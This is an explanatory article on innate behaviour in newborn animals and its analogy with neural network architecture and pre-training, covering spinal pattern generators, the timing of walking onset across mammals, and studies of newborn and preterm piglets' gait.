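# Innate behaviour in animals and the analogy with neural network architecture and pre-training

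## What "innate" means, and how newborn animals came to be compared with neural networks

Innate behaviour is behaviour an animal can produce without having learned it. The clearest cases come from newborns that walk, swim, hunt or flee within minutes or hours of birth. Machine learning researchers have compared these newborns with artificial neural networks and asked how capable a network could be before it trains on a task. The comparison draws on developmental biology, neuroscience and computer science, which use some of the same words for different things.

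A blue wildebeest calf stands, on average, six minutes after birth and walks within 30 minutes. In *Neonatal Handling Affects Durably Bonding and Social Development*, foals left alone with their mothers first stood 16 to 111 minutes after birth and first nursed after 37 to 161 minutes. Ducklings swim soon after hatching. Spiders are "born ready to hunt", as the neuroscientist Anthony Zador writes in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (2019).

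Zoologists call such young *precocial*, meaning that they are born or hatched able to move about and sense the world. *Altricial* young are born helpless and mature under parental care. A newborn kitten cannot see, hear or maintain its own body temperature. The two words describe the ends of a continuum. Calves of the hartebeest, a close relative of the wildebeest, may need half an hour or more to stand and cannot keep up with their mothers for the first week. Many precocial chicks that find their own food still depend on a parent's body heat. Both words describe the state of the young at birth, not how their abilities arose.

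Time since birth is a poor guide to whether a behaviour is innate. Zador lists a squirrel that jumps between trees within months of birth alongside a colt that walks within hours, but the squirrel has had months to practise. Some of what looks like learning over such a period is *maturation*, a change in behaviour caused by growth of the body and nervous system, and it takes an experiment to tell the two apart. Closely related species of deer mice, for example, dig burrows that differ greatly in length and complexity. When mothers of one species foster pups of another, the pups still grow up to dig like their biological parents. This rules out learning from the foster mother, though not every other kind of experience.

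### Four meanings of one word

In 1991 the behavioural biologist Patrick Bateson counted at least six meanings of "innate", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009). In *Innateness and the sciences* (2006), Mameli and Bateson reviewed twenty-six candidate definitions and found eight workable. Four meanings matter most for a comparison with machines: present at birth, unlearned, encoded in the genome, and developing the same way across normal environments.

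Presence at birth does not work as a definition of "innate". Animals can learn before birth, so a behaviour present at birth may be learned. Much sexual and parental behaviour that people readily class as innate appears only in adulthood, and the human smile appears in the fifth or sixth week after birth.

"Unlearned" is closer to what psychologists mean by "innate". Biologists more often contrast "innate" with "acquired", which is a broader term than "learned". In *Innateness*, the philosopher André Ariew remarks that cuts and scratches are acquired but not learned. The same is true of sex in some turtle species, where eggs incubated above about 30 °C become females and cooler ones become males.

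Encoding in the genome is the hardest of the four to make precise, though it sounds the most scientific. Every trait needs both genes and an environment. Strictly speaking, genes code for the order of amino acids in proteins, and many causal steps lie between that and a behaviour. Northcott and Piccinini, in *Conceived This Way*, try to preserve the underlying idea by treating innateness as a matter of degree. On their account, a trait is innate to the extent that factors intrinsic to the organism at its origin cause it. Zador describes most animal behaviour as encoded in the genome, but adds that the genome holds rules for wiring a brain and does not encode behaviours directly.

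Defining innate traits as those that develop the same way across normal environments includes too much. Almost every child comes to believe that water is a liquid, and only an upbringing without liquid water would prevent it, but children learn this from experience with water. Sameness also can't be measured on a single scale. Male cowbirds develop much the same song whichever other males they hear, whereas song sparrows are highly sensitive to the songs of other males. If researchers vary courtship with females instead, cowbird song changes more than song sparrow song. Which species has the "more innate" song therefore depends on which part of the environment researchers vary.

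A mallard duckling's preference for its own species' maternal call is innate in some of these senses but not others. Mallard mothers use this call to lead their broods from the nest, and newly hatched ducklings prefer it to the calls of other species, even when experimenters have incubated the eggs in isolation. So the preference is present at hatching, typical of the species and independent of hearing a mother. But the psychologist Gilbert Gottlieb noticed that ducklings begin to vocalise inside the egg, and he prevented some from doing so. According to *Developmental and dynamic systems*, these ducklings did not show the preference, and those that heard a chicken's call before hatching came to prefer that call. Because a duckling's calls in the egg differ in many ways from the adult call, Mameli and Bateson conclude that hearing them neither teaches the duckling the adult call nor merely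 keeps development going.

People who show that a behaviour is innate in one of these senses tend to assume that it is innate in the others. In a questionnaire about birdsong, scientists were as ready as laypeople to call a song innate because of a single feature, such as being typical of the species. Nicholas Shea, in *New thinking, innateness and inherited representation*, calls one common inference, from "adaptation" to "innate" to "unlearned", highly unreliable. Griffiths (2001) goes further in *What is Innateness?*, judging the concept "irretrievably confused" and recommending new, neutral terms for each of the notions involved. The philosopher Fiona Cowie replies that vague concepts can still lead to good research, and points to the study of language acquisition that Noam Chomsky began.

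Griffiths is probably right about the word's record, but it is too common in the literature on both animals and machines to avoid. From here on, "innate" describes a capacity that develops without the animal learning it from relevant experience. The capacity need not be complete at birth, and it may depend on food, warmth or gravity. Because the definition depends on which experience is relevant, a careful claim names the experience it excludes. For example, the mallard's preference is innate with respect to hearing its mother, but not with respect to hearing itself. In a deprivation experiment, researchers rear an animal without the chance to learn a behaviour and then test for it. The ethologist Niko Tinbergen similarly concluded that such an experiment can show only which features of the environment had no influence.

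### Networks, weights and training

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple units joined by connections, loosely modelled on nerve cells and synapses. Each connection has a *weight*, an adjustable number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. A unit multiplies each incoming number by the weight of its connection, adds up the results, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the result on. The function might, for instance, keep a positive sum and replace a negative one with zero. The network's *architecture* specifies which units it has, how they connect and what function each computes. If every unit connects to every other, a network of N units has, by Zador's count, N² weights and N thresholds, which comes to 1,001,000 adjustable numbers for a thousand units.

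*Training* sets those numbers. In supervised learning, a training program feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from the right answer, shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. In reinforcement learning, a reward signal replaces the right answers.

A network's *initialisation* is the set of values its weights have before training on a given task begins. Engineers often choose these values at random, but they can also take them from earlier training. *Pre-training* is training on a large general dataset, and *fine-tuning* is further training that adapts the network to a particular use. In Zador's example, a network that has learned to classify elephants and giraffes can serve as the starting point for one that distinguishes trees or cars. Engineers pre-train large language models by having them predict the next word, or fragment of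 a word, across an enormous body of text.

Data alone never determine which solution a network should reach. Zador illustrates this by asking which number follows 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people answer 10, but a polynomial of degree four has five adjustable coefficients, so it can pass exactly through those four points and any fifth value, including 42. A method restricted to straight lines must answer 10. This restriction is an *inductive bias*, a preference for some solutions over others that does not come from the data. Where it suits the problem, it makes up for missing data. An *architectural prior* is an inductive bias that comes from the network's structure. The standard example is the convolutional network for images, which applies the same small set of weights at every position in a picture, so it can detect the same pattern anywhere.

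### Where a network can hold something before it learns a task

The three places are the architecture, the initial weights and the learning rule, which is the procedure that changes the weights in response to data.

An architecture can't compute anything without weights, so measuring what it contributes requires choosing some, and the choice affects the result. *Innate performance*, meaning how well a network does a task before any training on it, is therefore always a property of an architecture and a set of weights together. Gaier and Ha (2019), in *Weight Agnostic Neural Networks*, gave every connection in a network the same value and tried several values in turn.

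Random initial weights hold no information about the task, while those of a pre-trained language model encode nearly everything it can do before fine-tuning. The phrase "pre-trained architecture" obscures this difference, because pre-training ordinarily changes only the weights. A pre-trained network and a randomly initialised one can therefore have the same architecture but very different abilities.

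A network's learning rule does not affect its innate performance. Two networks with the same architecture and weights behave identically on their first attempt, even if their learning rules differ, and begin to behave differently only as they train. The rough parallel in animals is inherited machinery for learning particular things. When rat pups first explore an open space outside the nest, cells in the hippocampus, a brain region that supports memory and navigation, begin to form a map of it. Zador interprets this to mean that the tendency to form such maps is innate and that the rat learns the content of each one.

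The three places are less distinct in brains. Zador uses "wiring" for both which neurons connect and how strongly, so a newborn's wiring corresponds to a network's architecture and initial weights together. The table lists the usual pairings.

| In the animal | Proposed machine counterpart | Disputed? |
|---|---|---|
| Genome | A compact set of wiring rules, or the weights inherited from pre-training | Yes. Inherited weights spell out every connection strength, and a mammal's genome is too small to do so |
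| Embryonic development | The step that expands a compact description into a full network | Yes. Ordinary training has no such step, and embryos such as the mallard's gain experience during it |
| Wiring at birth | Architecture plus initial weights | In part. The pairing itself is fairly safe, but researchers differ over which of the two should hold the skill |
| Lifetime learning | Training on the task, or fine-tuning | Yes. Training a network from random weights may stand for evolution as well |

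The doubt about lifetime learning comes from a difference in vocabulary. For a neuroscientist, learning is a lasting change in behaviour caused by an animal's own experience. In machine learning, the word covers any process that extracts regularities from data and stores them in a network's parameters, and a network has no clear "lifetime" to separate learning from evolution. Zador describes animals as the product of two nested optimisation processes, an *outer loop* of evolution across generations and an *inner loop* of learning within one life. A network that starts from random weights has to get from its training data what an animal gets from both loops. Zador suggests, half seriously, that "supervised evolution" would be as accurate a name for supervised learning.

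### A short history of the comparison

The idea that evolution resembles learning is older than the comparison with neural networks. In 1965 the ethologist Konrad Lorenz, answering critics of the word "innate", argued that an animal's fit to its environment contains information, and asked where that information came from. A manual worker grows calluses where the skin rubs, but ostriches are born with calluses at the pressure points on their legs. Lorenz reasoned that natural selection, itself a kind of trial and error, must have put this advance "knowledge" in the genome. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec applied a similar idea to machines. He wrote that the sensory and motor parts of the human brain encode a billion years of experience in surviving, which is why tasks that are easy for humans are so hard to program.

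In 2019, Gaier and Ha explicitly brought precocial animals into the comparison. Their paper opens with lizard and snake hatchlings that escape predators, ducks that swim and eat on their own shortly after hatching, and turkeys that recognise predators by sight. Engineers, they noted, usually choose an architecture and then use a learning algorithm to find its weights. Gaier and Ha searched instead for architectures that could do a task with untrained weights, and reported finding them for several simulated control tasks, including walking on two legs. They claimed that a network's architecture can itself encode a solution.

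In a paper published in August of the same year, Zador made the broader claim that most animal behaviour does not come from clever learning algorithms of any kind. He compared two imaginary species that reach the same adult ability. One is at 98% of that level at birth, while the other starts at 50% and needs a month of learning to catch up. All else being equal, the first will outcompete the second, because more of its young survive that month and its generations are shorter. Learning is an advantage where the environment changes too fast for inheritance to keep up, or where it raises the final level of ability. Because a genome is far too small to list all the connections in a mammal's brain, Zador argued that evolution must act on rules for wiring, and he suggested that engineers could optimise the wiring of artificial networks too.

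By the time the analogy reached a wide audience, it concerned large language models. In October 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and early member of OpenAI, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. Karpathy's example, from a blog post that the programmer Simon Willison identifies as *Animals vs Ghosts*, was a zebra that runs after its mother a few minutes after birth. He said that reinforcement learning could not account for this and that evolution must have some way of encoding the weights of a brain in DNA, though he did not know how it worked. He was still wary of using animals as a model, because developers train language models to imitate human writing and do not evolve them. He called pre-training "crappy evolution", the practical way to reach a starting point with knowledge and intelligence built in. Patel objected that evolution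 supplies an algorithm for finding knowledge, whereas pre-training supplies the knowledge itself.

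## How a newborn animal walks: spinal circuits, timing of birth and the first hours

A zebra foal running after its mother for the first time must repeatedly contract the muscles of its four legs in the right order. Circuits in the spinal cord produce most of that order. The brain signals the start and sets the general level of drive, the spinal circuits turn this into alternating commands to the muscles, and signals from the moving limbs correct the timing.

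Each leg's step has two phases. In *stance*, the foot is on the ground and the active muscles are mainly extensors, which straighten the leg. In *swing*, the flexors bend the leg, lift it and carry it forward. When a mammal speeds up, stance gets shorter and swing lasts almost as long as before, as Rybak, Shevtsova and colleagues (2024) note in *Operation regimes of spinal circuits controlling locomotion*.

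The signal to start walking comes from the brainstem. Some of the evidence comes from decerebrate cats, whose higher brain regions have been surgically disconnected. Such a cat steps on a treadmill when an electrode stimulates a small area of the midbrain, and increasing the strength of the stimulation alone turns a slow walk into a trot and then a gallop. Dewolf, Sylos-Labini and colleagues (2020) review this work in *Emergence of Different Gaits in Infancy* and suggest that the descending signal sets speed and gait while the spinal circuits coordinate the movement.

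### A stepping rhythm without sensation

In the early twentieth century, the physiologist Charles Sherrington thought of walking as a chain of reflexes, in which the sensation from each leg movement triggers the next movement. If he was right, a leg that could feel nothing should not be able to step.

In 1911 Thomas Graham Brown, who worked in Sherrington's laboratory in Liverpool, published an experiment that contradicted this, described by Calabrese and Marder (2026) in *Blue plaque review series*. He cut the sensory nerve roots of a cat's hind legs, so that signals from the legs could not reach the spinal cord. He also disabled every hind-leg muscle except a flexor and an extensor, which bend and straighten one ankle, and tied their tendons by threads and levers to a recording drum. Then he cut the spinal cord just above the segments that control the hind legs. At first mostly the flexor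 contracted, then the two muscles alternated in a regular rhythm, and finally the extensor stayed contracted. The alternation hardly differed from the stepping he recorded when sensation was intact.

After the cut, neither the brain nor the legs could be timing the muscles, so the timing had to come from the isolated stretch of spinal cord. Graham Brown thought that a rhythm produced in the cord might be enough for a cat on a flat floor, but that a cat stalking prey over rough ground would still need sensory reflexes to fit each step to the terrain. He later found stepping in cats, rabbits and guinea pigs under anaesthesia deep enough to abolish their reflexes, according to *Preclinical evidence supporting the clinical development of central pattern generator-modulating therapies*. In 1915 he reported stepping movements in cat fetuses, which suggested to him that the circuit's organisation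 was innate and not learned.

Sherrington explained the 1911 result away, and most physiologists ignored it for half a century. Opinion turned after 1961, when Donald Wilson removed all sensory input from locusts' wings and found that the insects still beat them in a coordinated rhythm, though more slowly than in normal flight. From the 1970s the neuroscientist Sten Grillner and his colleagues studied spinal animals, whose spinal cords have been cut off from the brain. They established that the dogfish's swimming rhythm arises within the cord, and then analysed the lamprey's swimming circuit, now one of the best understood in any vertebrate.

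Biologists call such a circuit a *central pattern generator*. It produces a rhythmic movement command without rhythmic input. *Computational Modeling of Spinal Locomotor Circuitry in the Age of Molecular Genetics* describes these circuits as ubiquitous among vertebrates and invertebrates. The brain normally has to switch them on.

### Two groups of neurons that take turns

Graham Brown also proposed how a piece of spinal cord could produce a rhythm. In his *half-centre model*, one group of neurons excites the flexors of a leg, another excites the extensors, and each group inhibits the other. Both receive steady excitation. While the extensor group fires, it keeps the flexor group silent. After a while the extensor group tires and inhibits the flexor group less, so the flexor group begins to fire and silences the extensor group in turn.

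The tiring is essential. Kohler, Stratmann and colleagues (2020), in *Biological data questions the support of the self inhibition*, prove this with a model that leaves it out. Let v₁ and v₂ be the firing rates of the two groups, w₁ and w₂ the strengths of the inhibition between them (both negative numbers), and E₁ and E₂ the steady excitation:

dv₁/dt = w₁v₂ + E₁

dv₂/dt = w₂v₁ + E₂

Such a system can swing back and forth only if its eigenvalues, the numbers that determine how a departure from balance grows or shrinks, have an imaginary part. Here the eigenvalues are +√(w₁w₂) and −√(w₁w₂). Both are real because w₁ and w₂ are negative, which makes their product positive. Because one eigenvalue is positive, any small lead grows, and whichever group gets ahead stays ahead. The system still can't swing if each group also inhibits itself in proportion to its current firing. To swing back and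 forth, each group needs something that builds up with a delay.

The Matsuoka oscillator, which engineers and neuroscientists use widely, adds exactly that. *Computer simulations of neural mechanisms*, which uses one such oscillator for each of a person's four limbs, gives the equations for a flexor unit and an extensor unit. In slightly simplified notation, with 1 for the flexor and 2 for the extensor, they are:

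τ · dx₁/dt = c − x₁ − βv₁ − η[x₂]⁺

T · dv₁/dt = −v₁ + [x₁]⁺

τ · dx₂/dt = c − x₂ − βv₂ − η[x₁]⁺

T · dv₂/dt = −v₂ + [x₂]⁺

Here x is a unit's activity and v is its fatigue. The brackets [x]⁺ mean x when x is positive and zero otherwise, because a neuron cannot fire at a negative rate. [x]⁺ is also the command the unit sends to its muscle. The constant c is the steady drive from the brain, β sets how strongly fatigue holds a unit back, and η sets how strongly each unit inhibits the other. The time constants τ and T set how quickly activity and fatigue change, respectively, and T is longer. Sensory feedback is a further term added to or subtracted from the equations for x.

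In this example, c is 1, β and η are both 2.5, and T is five times τ. At the start, the flexor is firing and both units are rested.

1. The flexor's activity rises towards 1. It inhibits the extensor with a strength of up to 2.5, which far exceeds the extensor's drive of 1, so the extensor is silent. The leg swings forward.
2. The flexor's fatigue builds up and its activity falls. Left to itself it would settle at c/(1 + β), or about 0.29.
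3. It never gets there. When its activity drops to 0.4, the inhibition it exerts is 2.5 × 0.4 = 1, which only just cancels the extensor's drive. Below that point the extensor starts to fire.
4. The extensor now inhibits the flexor, which weakens the flexor's hold on the extensor, which lets the extensor fire harder. The switch is therefore quick. The foot comes down and the leg pushes.
5. While the flexor is silent its fatigue fades, and the extensor's builds up. Once the flexor's remaining fatigue and the inhibition on it together fall below its drive, the flexor fires again and the next step begins.

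The two units alternate only if the strength of the inhibition between them, η, is within a certain range. A unit firing alone tires until its output settles at c/(1 + β), so it inhibits its partner by ηc/(1 + β). The partner can start firing only if this is less than its own drive c, so η must be less than 1 + β. If η is larger, one unit suppresses the other permanently. If η is too small, both units fire steadily at a middling level, and a similar calculation on small differences between them puts the lower limit at 1 + τ/T. With the numbers above, η must lie between 1.2 and 3.5. A single unit cannot sustain a rhythm at any level of input, as *Bifurcation analysis of a two-neuron central pattern generator model* (2024) points out.

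These four equations, with a handful of constants, produce alternation from a steady input, and nothing in them has to be learned from walking. The alternation persists over a fairly wide range of constants, so growth only has to produce roughly the right connections. This makes the half-centre an attractive explanation of newborn walking.

### How far the half-centre model holds

Real neurons can behave in this way. Calabrese and Marder describe experiments on pairs of neurons from a crab's stomach ganglion that are silent when isolated. When researchers used a computer to inject the currents that mutual inhibition would cause, together with a current that slowly excites an inhibited cell, the two neurons began to fire in alternating bursts. In leeches, pairs of neurons that inhibit each other drive the heartbeat. The neurons can switch by *release*, in which the active neuron's firing weakens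 and it stops inhibiting the other, or by *escape*, in which the inhibited neuron overcomes the inhibition while the other is still firing. Graham Brown had anticipated both possibilities, although he knew almost nothing about how inhibition works in a cell.

The case is weaker for walking in mammals. Kohler and colleagues note that much of the evidence for fatigue in spinal neurons comes from slices of tissue from newborn or juvenile animals. In living adult mammals, the firing of spinal neurons does not slow down on a scale that would matter for walking. They simulated two substitutes for fatigue: synapses that weaken with use, and an extra pool of inhibitory neurons whose activity builds up gradually. Both produced alternation, but only over part of the range of 1 to 10 cycles a second that walking and running require, and with settings that seem unlikely in a living adult. This objection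 concerns adults, however, and tissue from newborns is the relevant evidence for an animal in its first hours of life.

It is also unclear whether the rhythm depends on mutual inhibition. Researchers have cut the spinal cord into left and right halves in tadpoles, lampreys, salamanders, turtles, mice and rats, and one half alone could still produce rhythmic bursts. *Fast Silencing Reveals a Lost Role for Reciprocal Inhibition in Locomotion* cites these results to explain why Graham Brown's proposal has had little support on this point, but, as its title indicates, it argues that silencing neurons faster reveals a role for mutual inhibition. The surgical results count most directly against a need for mutual inhibition between left and right, and leave open whether it is needed between flexors and extensors on the same side.

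The simple oscillator also doesn't explain why a stronger signal from the midbrain makes a cat move faster. If the drive c doubles in its equations, every x and v doubles too, but the timing doesn't change.

Rybak and colleagues address this with a larger computer model of the circuits for a cat's two hind legs, in which each group of neurons can burst by itself under some conditions. They compared it with recordings from seven intact and six spinal cats on a treadmill. From 0.4 to 1.0 metres per second, both sets of cats adjusted their steps to speed in much the same way, although the spinal cats had only feedback from their hind legs to guide them. In the model, different mechanisms produce this similar stepping. At low drive the circuit cannot oscillate by itself, and it stays in extension until an outside signal, such as one from the leg, tips it into flexion. At higher drive the flexor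 group bursts by itself and sets the rhythm of the extensor group, and more drive produces faster steps. At still higher drive the two groups work as a classical half-centre, and the length of the cycle hardly changes with drive, as in the Matsuoka pair.

If the model is right, Sherrington was correct about slow walking (below about 0.4 metres per second in an intact cat) and about spinal cats at every speed, while Graham Brown was correct about faster movement. It is well established that the spinal cord can produce a stepping rhythm, but not how it does so in mammals. The neurons that make up the walking circuit in the vertebrate cord have not been fully identified, and Calabrese and Marder write that "the CPG" (central pattern generator) for locomotion continues to elude researchers.

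### The same muscle patterns in babies, rats and birds

A human newborn held upright over a surface makes stepping movements, though it won't walk for about a year. These steps are irregular and usually disappear within weeks. In 2011 Nadia Dominici, Francesco Lacquaniti and colleagues compared them with the steps of older people and other animals. They recorded electrical activity in 24 walking muscles in newborns, toddlers, preschoolers and adults, according to Science News' *Two feet or four, software is the same*.

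The activity of each of these muscles is mostly a mixture of the same few basic patterns, each of which rises and falls at a particular moment in the step. Dewolf and colleagues estimate that four such patterns explain about 90% of the variance in species including dogs and humans. Newborn babies had only two, both long and wave-like, which support part of the body's weight and swing the leg. Older children and adults kept these and added two more with short, sharp peaks, which time the muscles precisely and save energy. Newborn rats had almost the same two patterns as newborn babies, and the patterns of adult rats, cats, macaques and guinea fowl closely resembled those of human toddlers.

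Lacquaniti infers that all walking vertebrates inherited one ancestral network and that development adds to it. The evidence is indirect, because electrodes on muscles do not show which neurons produced the activity. Different circuits might send similar commands because legs have to hold up a body and swing forward. This explanation fits newborns less well, since a baby held in the air and a rat pup a few days from walking are hardly performing the same mechanical task as an adult.

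The order in which movement patterns develop varies between species. Dewolf and colleagues note that chicks run almost as well as adults very early in life, and that their running matures before their walking. In zebrafish, the neurons for fast swimming form before those for slower movements. An animal that hatches into danger may need to run before it needs a well-coordinated walk.

### Counting from conception

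If newborn babies and newborn rats share the beginnings of a walking circuit with hoofed animals, something else must explain why a calf walks within half an hour and a child at about one year. The neurophysiologist Martin Garwicz, with Maria Christensson and Elia Psouni, offered an explanation in *A unifying model for timing of walking onset* (2009). They measured the time to an animal's first steps from conception rather than from birth, in 24 species from 11 orders of placental mammals that habitually walk on the ground, including aardvarks, camels, guinea pigs, hippos and chimpanzees.

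Adult brain mass alone accounted for 94% of the variance between species in the time from conception to walking. A yes-or-no variable for the anatomy of the hind leg accounted for another 3.8%. Animals that stand with their heels on the ground, as humans and bears do, walk somewhat later than those that stand on their toes. Garwicz told Live Science, in *Study Reveals Why Infants Can't Walk*, that the pattern appears only when time is counted from conception. ENN's *Brain Size Predicts the Time it Takes Mammals to Walk* (2009) reported that a model fitted to the other 23 species predicted the age at which humans walk almost perfectly, so human babies walk at about the age expected for a mammal with a human-sized brain.

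Brain mass is a proxy for the time it takes to build a brain. The correlation can't show which part of the brain's growth has to happen before an animal can walk, or rule out that bones and muscles develop on a similar schedule. The sample also runs from elephant shrews to hippos, and over such a range a model can fit very well and still be days or weeks off in predicting when a particular species starts to walk.

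Work on brain development supports the same account. The Translating Time project puts 271 events in brain development, such as the birth of particular types of neuron and the growth of their connections, on one scale for 18 mammal species. Charvet and Finlay (2018), in *Comparing Adult Hippocampal Neurogenesis Across Species*, report that the order of events is so regular that the fitted dates correlate with the measured ones at 0.99. A mouse completes the sequence in about 30 days and a human in about 1,000. *Helpless infants are learning a foundation model* places locomotion in the sequence too, and disputes the common idea that human babies are helpless because they are born unusually early in their brain's development.

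Whether a species is precocial or altricial depends on when birth falls in the sequence of brain development. Sheep and elk have large brains that take a long time to develop. Their young walk soon after birth because gestation lasts until the brain reaches the stage at which a mammal can walk. A hoofed newborn's brain develops at the normal rate for its size, but mostly in the womb. Charvet and Finlay stress that evolution did not speed up development of the whole brain or finish the walking circuits ahead of the rest, though either might look easier.

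This explanation doesn't work for guinea pigs and spiny mice, which have small bodies and brains but are born furred, seeing and able to move about. A large, mature newborn body takes much longer to develop than a small brain, and in these animals the brain starts late. The first neurons appear well after they would in a similar species with helpless young. The extra weeks in the womb therefore give the body a head start rather than more time to refine the brain, which develops at its usual pace once it begins.

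A precocial newborn takes its first steps after a long period of development. By the time a wildebeest calf stands up, it has had its whole gestation to build the circuits it uses.

### Genes and the age of walking

Brain mass explains differences between species in when walking begins, but within a species some individuals walk much earlier than others. Most human infants take their first unaided steps between 8 and 18 months. Gui, Hollowell and colleagues (2025) studied the genetic contribution to this variation in *Genome-wide association meta-analysis of age at onset of walking*, using data from 70,560 children of European ancestry from Norway, the Netherlands and Britain. A genome-wide association study tests, at millions of places where people's DNA commonly differs, whether one version of the sequence goes with a higher value of a trait.

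The team found 11 places in the genome that were reliably associated with the age of walking. Common variants accounted for about 24% of the differences in walking age between children. Around 11,900 variants were needed to account for 90% of that share, so each has a tiny effect. A score that adds up a child's variants predicted 3 to 5.6% of the variation in children outside the original sample. An earlier study of 2,274 pairs of twins in England and Wales had estimated the heritability of walking age at 84%. Twin studies capture rare variants that association studies miss, but they can overestimate heritability if their assumptions fail.

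Some of the findings fit the idea that the age at which children start walking depends on brain development. The genes associated with this age are especially active in the brain between 19 and 24 weeks after conception. The genetic score was related to the size at birth of brain structures involved in movement. Variants linked to later walking also tend to be linked to a more folded cortex.

Heritability describes how far genetic differences explain differences between people in a particular population, so neither 24% nor 84% measures the degree to which walking is innate. A gene that every child carries in the same form contributes nothing to heritability, even if it is necessary for building a spinal cord. A trait can also be highly heritable and still depend on practice. Gui and colleagues list opportunity to practise among the likely influences on walking age, along with nutrition, culture,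 body dimensions and the length of gestation. Their study is mainly evidence about the pace of development, and it suggests that this pace depends on very many genes with small effects.

### A piglet's first four days

In *How innate is locomotion in precocial animals?* (2017), Vanden Hole, Goyens and colleagues studied how well newborn piglets walk. They filmed 14 piglets from seven litters on a Belgian farm at 0, 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 24, 26, 28 and 96 hours after birth. All had a normal birth weight and were vigorous at birth. The piglets walked at their own pace through a 1.5-metre corridor with a rubber floor for grip and a transparent side wall. The team marked the position of each foot, and of the eye or an ear notch, frame by frame in 266 usable recordings. They compared the earlier recordings with those at 96 hours, because the piglets varied too much at birth for the first recording to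 serve as the standard.

A growing animal's gait changes even if its control of its legs does not, because longer legs take longer steps. The team corrected for this with the principle of *dynamic similarity*. Two animals move in a dynamically similar way if one movement becomes identical to the other when lengths, times and forces are each multiplied by a constant. With H for the height of the hind leg and g for the acceleration due to gravity, the corrected measures are:

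normalised speed = speed / √(gH)

normalised stride length = stride length / H

normalised stride frequency = stride frequency × √(H/g)

normalised duration = duration / √(H/g)

The results have no units. An animal with legs four times as long as another's has the same normalised speed when it walks twice as fast, since the square root of four is two. Growth alone should not change these numbers, so a change in them suggests a change in how the nervous system controls the legs.

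The piglets walked at 0.09 metres per second at birth and 0.23 at 96 hours, so their newborn speed was about 39% of the later one. After normalisation for leg height it was 50%, so leg height explains only part of the difference in speed.

| Measure | At birth, compared with 96 hours | Age at which it was stable |
|---|---|---|
| Timing between limbs | No significant difference | From birth |
| Normalised speed | 50% | 2 hours |
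| Normalised stride frequency | 85% | 1 hour |
| Normalised stride length | 73% | 4 hours |
| Normalised step length (the body's advance while the foot is down) | 79% | 4 hours |
| Normalised stance duration | 183% | 1 hour |
| Normalised swing duration | Similar at birth, but 25% shorter at 2 hours | 4 hours |
| Left-right asymmetry of stride frequency | 55%, against 10% at 96 hours | 8 hours |

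At every age, the two hind feet landed about half a cycle apart, as did the two front feet, in the footfall pattern of a walking adult pig. Vanden Hole and colleagues conclude that this timing between limbs is completely innate. Coupled pattern generators in the spinal cord would be expected to produce it. However, the delays between feet had standard deviations of 0.11 to 0.19 of a cycle, so a study of 14 animals would detect a large change but could easily miss a small one.

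Over the first hours, the movement of each of the piglets' legs improved and became steadier. The asymmetry index is the difference between the left and right values divided by their average, expressed as a percentage, so 0% is perfect symmetry and 200% is the maximum. For stride length it averaged 107% at birth, with very large variation between recordings, and 12% at 96 hours. Most of the indices fell to around 10% within 8 hours, about the level in healthy adult pigs. In humans, by contrast, normalised step length keeps increasing until age four.

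Some of the early change may not be neural. Leg height (H) rose quickly in the first two hours, mostly because the piglets stood more upright and not because they grew. Since H appears in every formula, this change in posture can by itself lower normalised stance duration, as the team acknowledge. Newborn piglets also have very small energy reserves and must drink within 20 to 30 minutes of birth. The team suggest that the short swing phase of the first two hours may save effort. Some piglets did not open their eyes for several hours.

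Vanden Hole and colleagues conclude that coordinated movement in pigs is "not entirely innate" and matures rapidly after birth. They count a feature as innate if it does not change after birth, whereas the sense used here depends on whether relevant experience causes the improvement. The recordings do not separate the effects of age and experience, because a piglet gains four hours of both between sessions and the recordings do not show how much each animal walked in that time.

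### Practice or maturation: pigs born early

Premature birth can partly separate the effect of maturation since conception from the effect of events after birth. A piglet born early has had the same opportunity to practise as a full-term piglet born on the same day, but less time since conception. If maturation since conception controls walking, the early piglet should lag by about as many days as it was born early. If only events after birth matter, it should not lag at all.

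In *Preterm Birth Affects Early Motor Development in Pigs* (2021), Vanden Hole, Ayuso and colleagues delivered 38 piglets by caesarean section after 106 days of gestation and 20 after 115 days, close to full term. They reared both groups by hand and filmed them 3, 4, 5, 8 and 18 days after birth. The two groups walked at the same speed, whether or not it was normalised, and normalised speed matured between days 5 and 8 in both. On day 5 the preterm piglets were 111 days from conception, four days fewer than the full-term piglets at birth.

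The preterm piglets reached the same speed with a different gait. Relative to their size, they took shorter, more frequent steps, and their steps were still shorter on day 18. Young, Mayerl and colleagues (2023) found similar differences in *Evaluating The Precocial-altricial Axis of Motor Skill at Birth*, which compared 29 pigs born at 94% of full term with 15 full-term pigs of the same age. The preterm pigs swayed more when standing, took shorter and more frequent strides, and tended to keep at least three feet on the ground. Their gait resembled that of altricial mammals. Their extensor muscles were as large, relative to the body, as those of the full-term pigs, so the team suspects that an immature nervous system caused the differences.

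Because filming began on day 3, it missed the first steps, where a delay would be most visible. The 2021 paper reviews other studies that did cover them. In one, piglets born 12 days early were 2 days late in first standing and walking, 5 days late on a score of locomotion and 11 days late on a score of balance and coordination. If these figures are right, different parts of walking develop on different timetables. Balance lagged by nearly all of the lost gestation, as expected if it depends on time since conception. Standing and first steps lagged by far less, so something about being born must bring them forward. The Garwicz model is of little help here, because it predicts when walking begins across species whose timetables differ by months, not shifts of a few days within one species. The evidence on balance is mixed, though. Most of the 2021 team's film-based measures of left-right symmetry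 showed no delay in the preterm group, while the 11-day figure came from scores that observers gave by eye.

At birth an animal starts to breathe and feed, its legs take its full weight, its hormones change, and it begins to practise moving. Preterm and full-term piglets of the same age have all gone through these changes, so comparing them can show that time since birth matters, but not which change is responsible.

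The two Vanden Hole studies also illustrate how hard it is to separate the effect of practice from other factors. The farm piglets in the 2017 study walked symmetrically within 8 hours, but the full-term piglets in the 2021 study did not do so on several of the same measures until some time between day 8 and day 18. The 2021 piglets had been delivered by caesarean section, fed by tube and kept alone in incubators for five days, whereas the farm piglets had a normal birth and stayed with the sow. The team mention less exercise as a possible reason for the delay, but delivery, food and company also differed. Isolating practice would require preventing some newborns from walking while keeping everything else about their first days the same, which neither study attempted.

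## Whether innate behaviour needs practice or experience before birth

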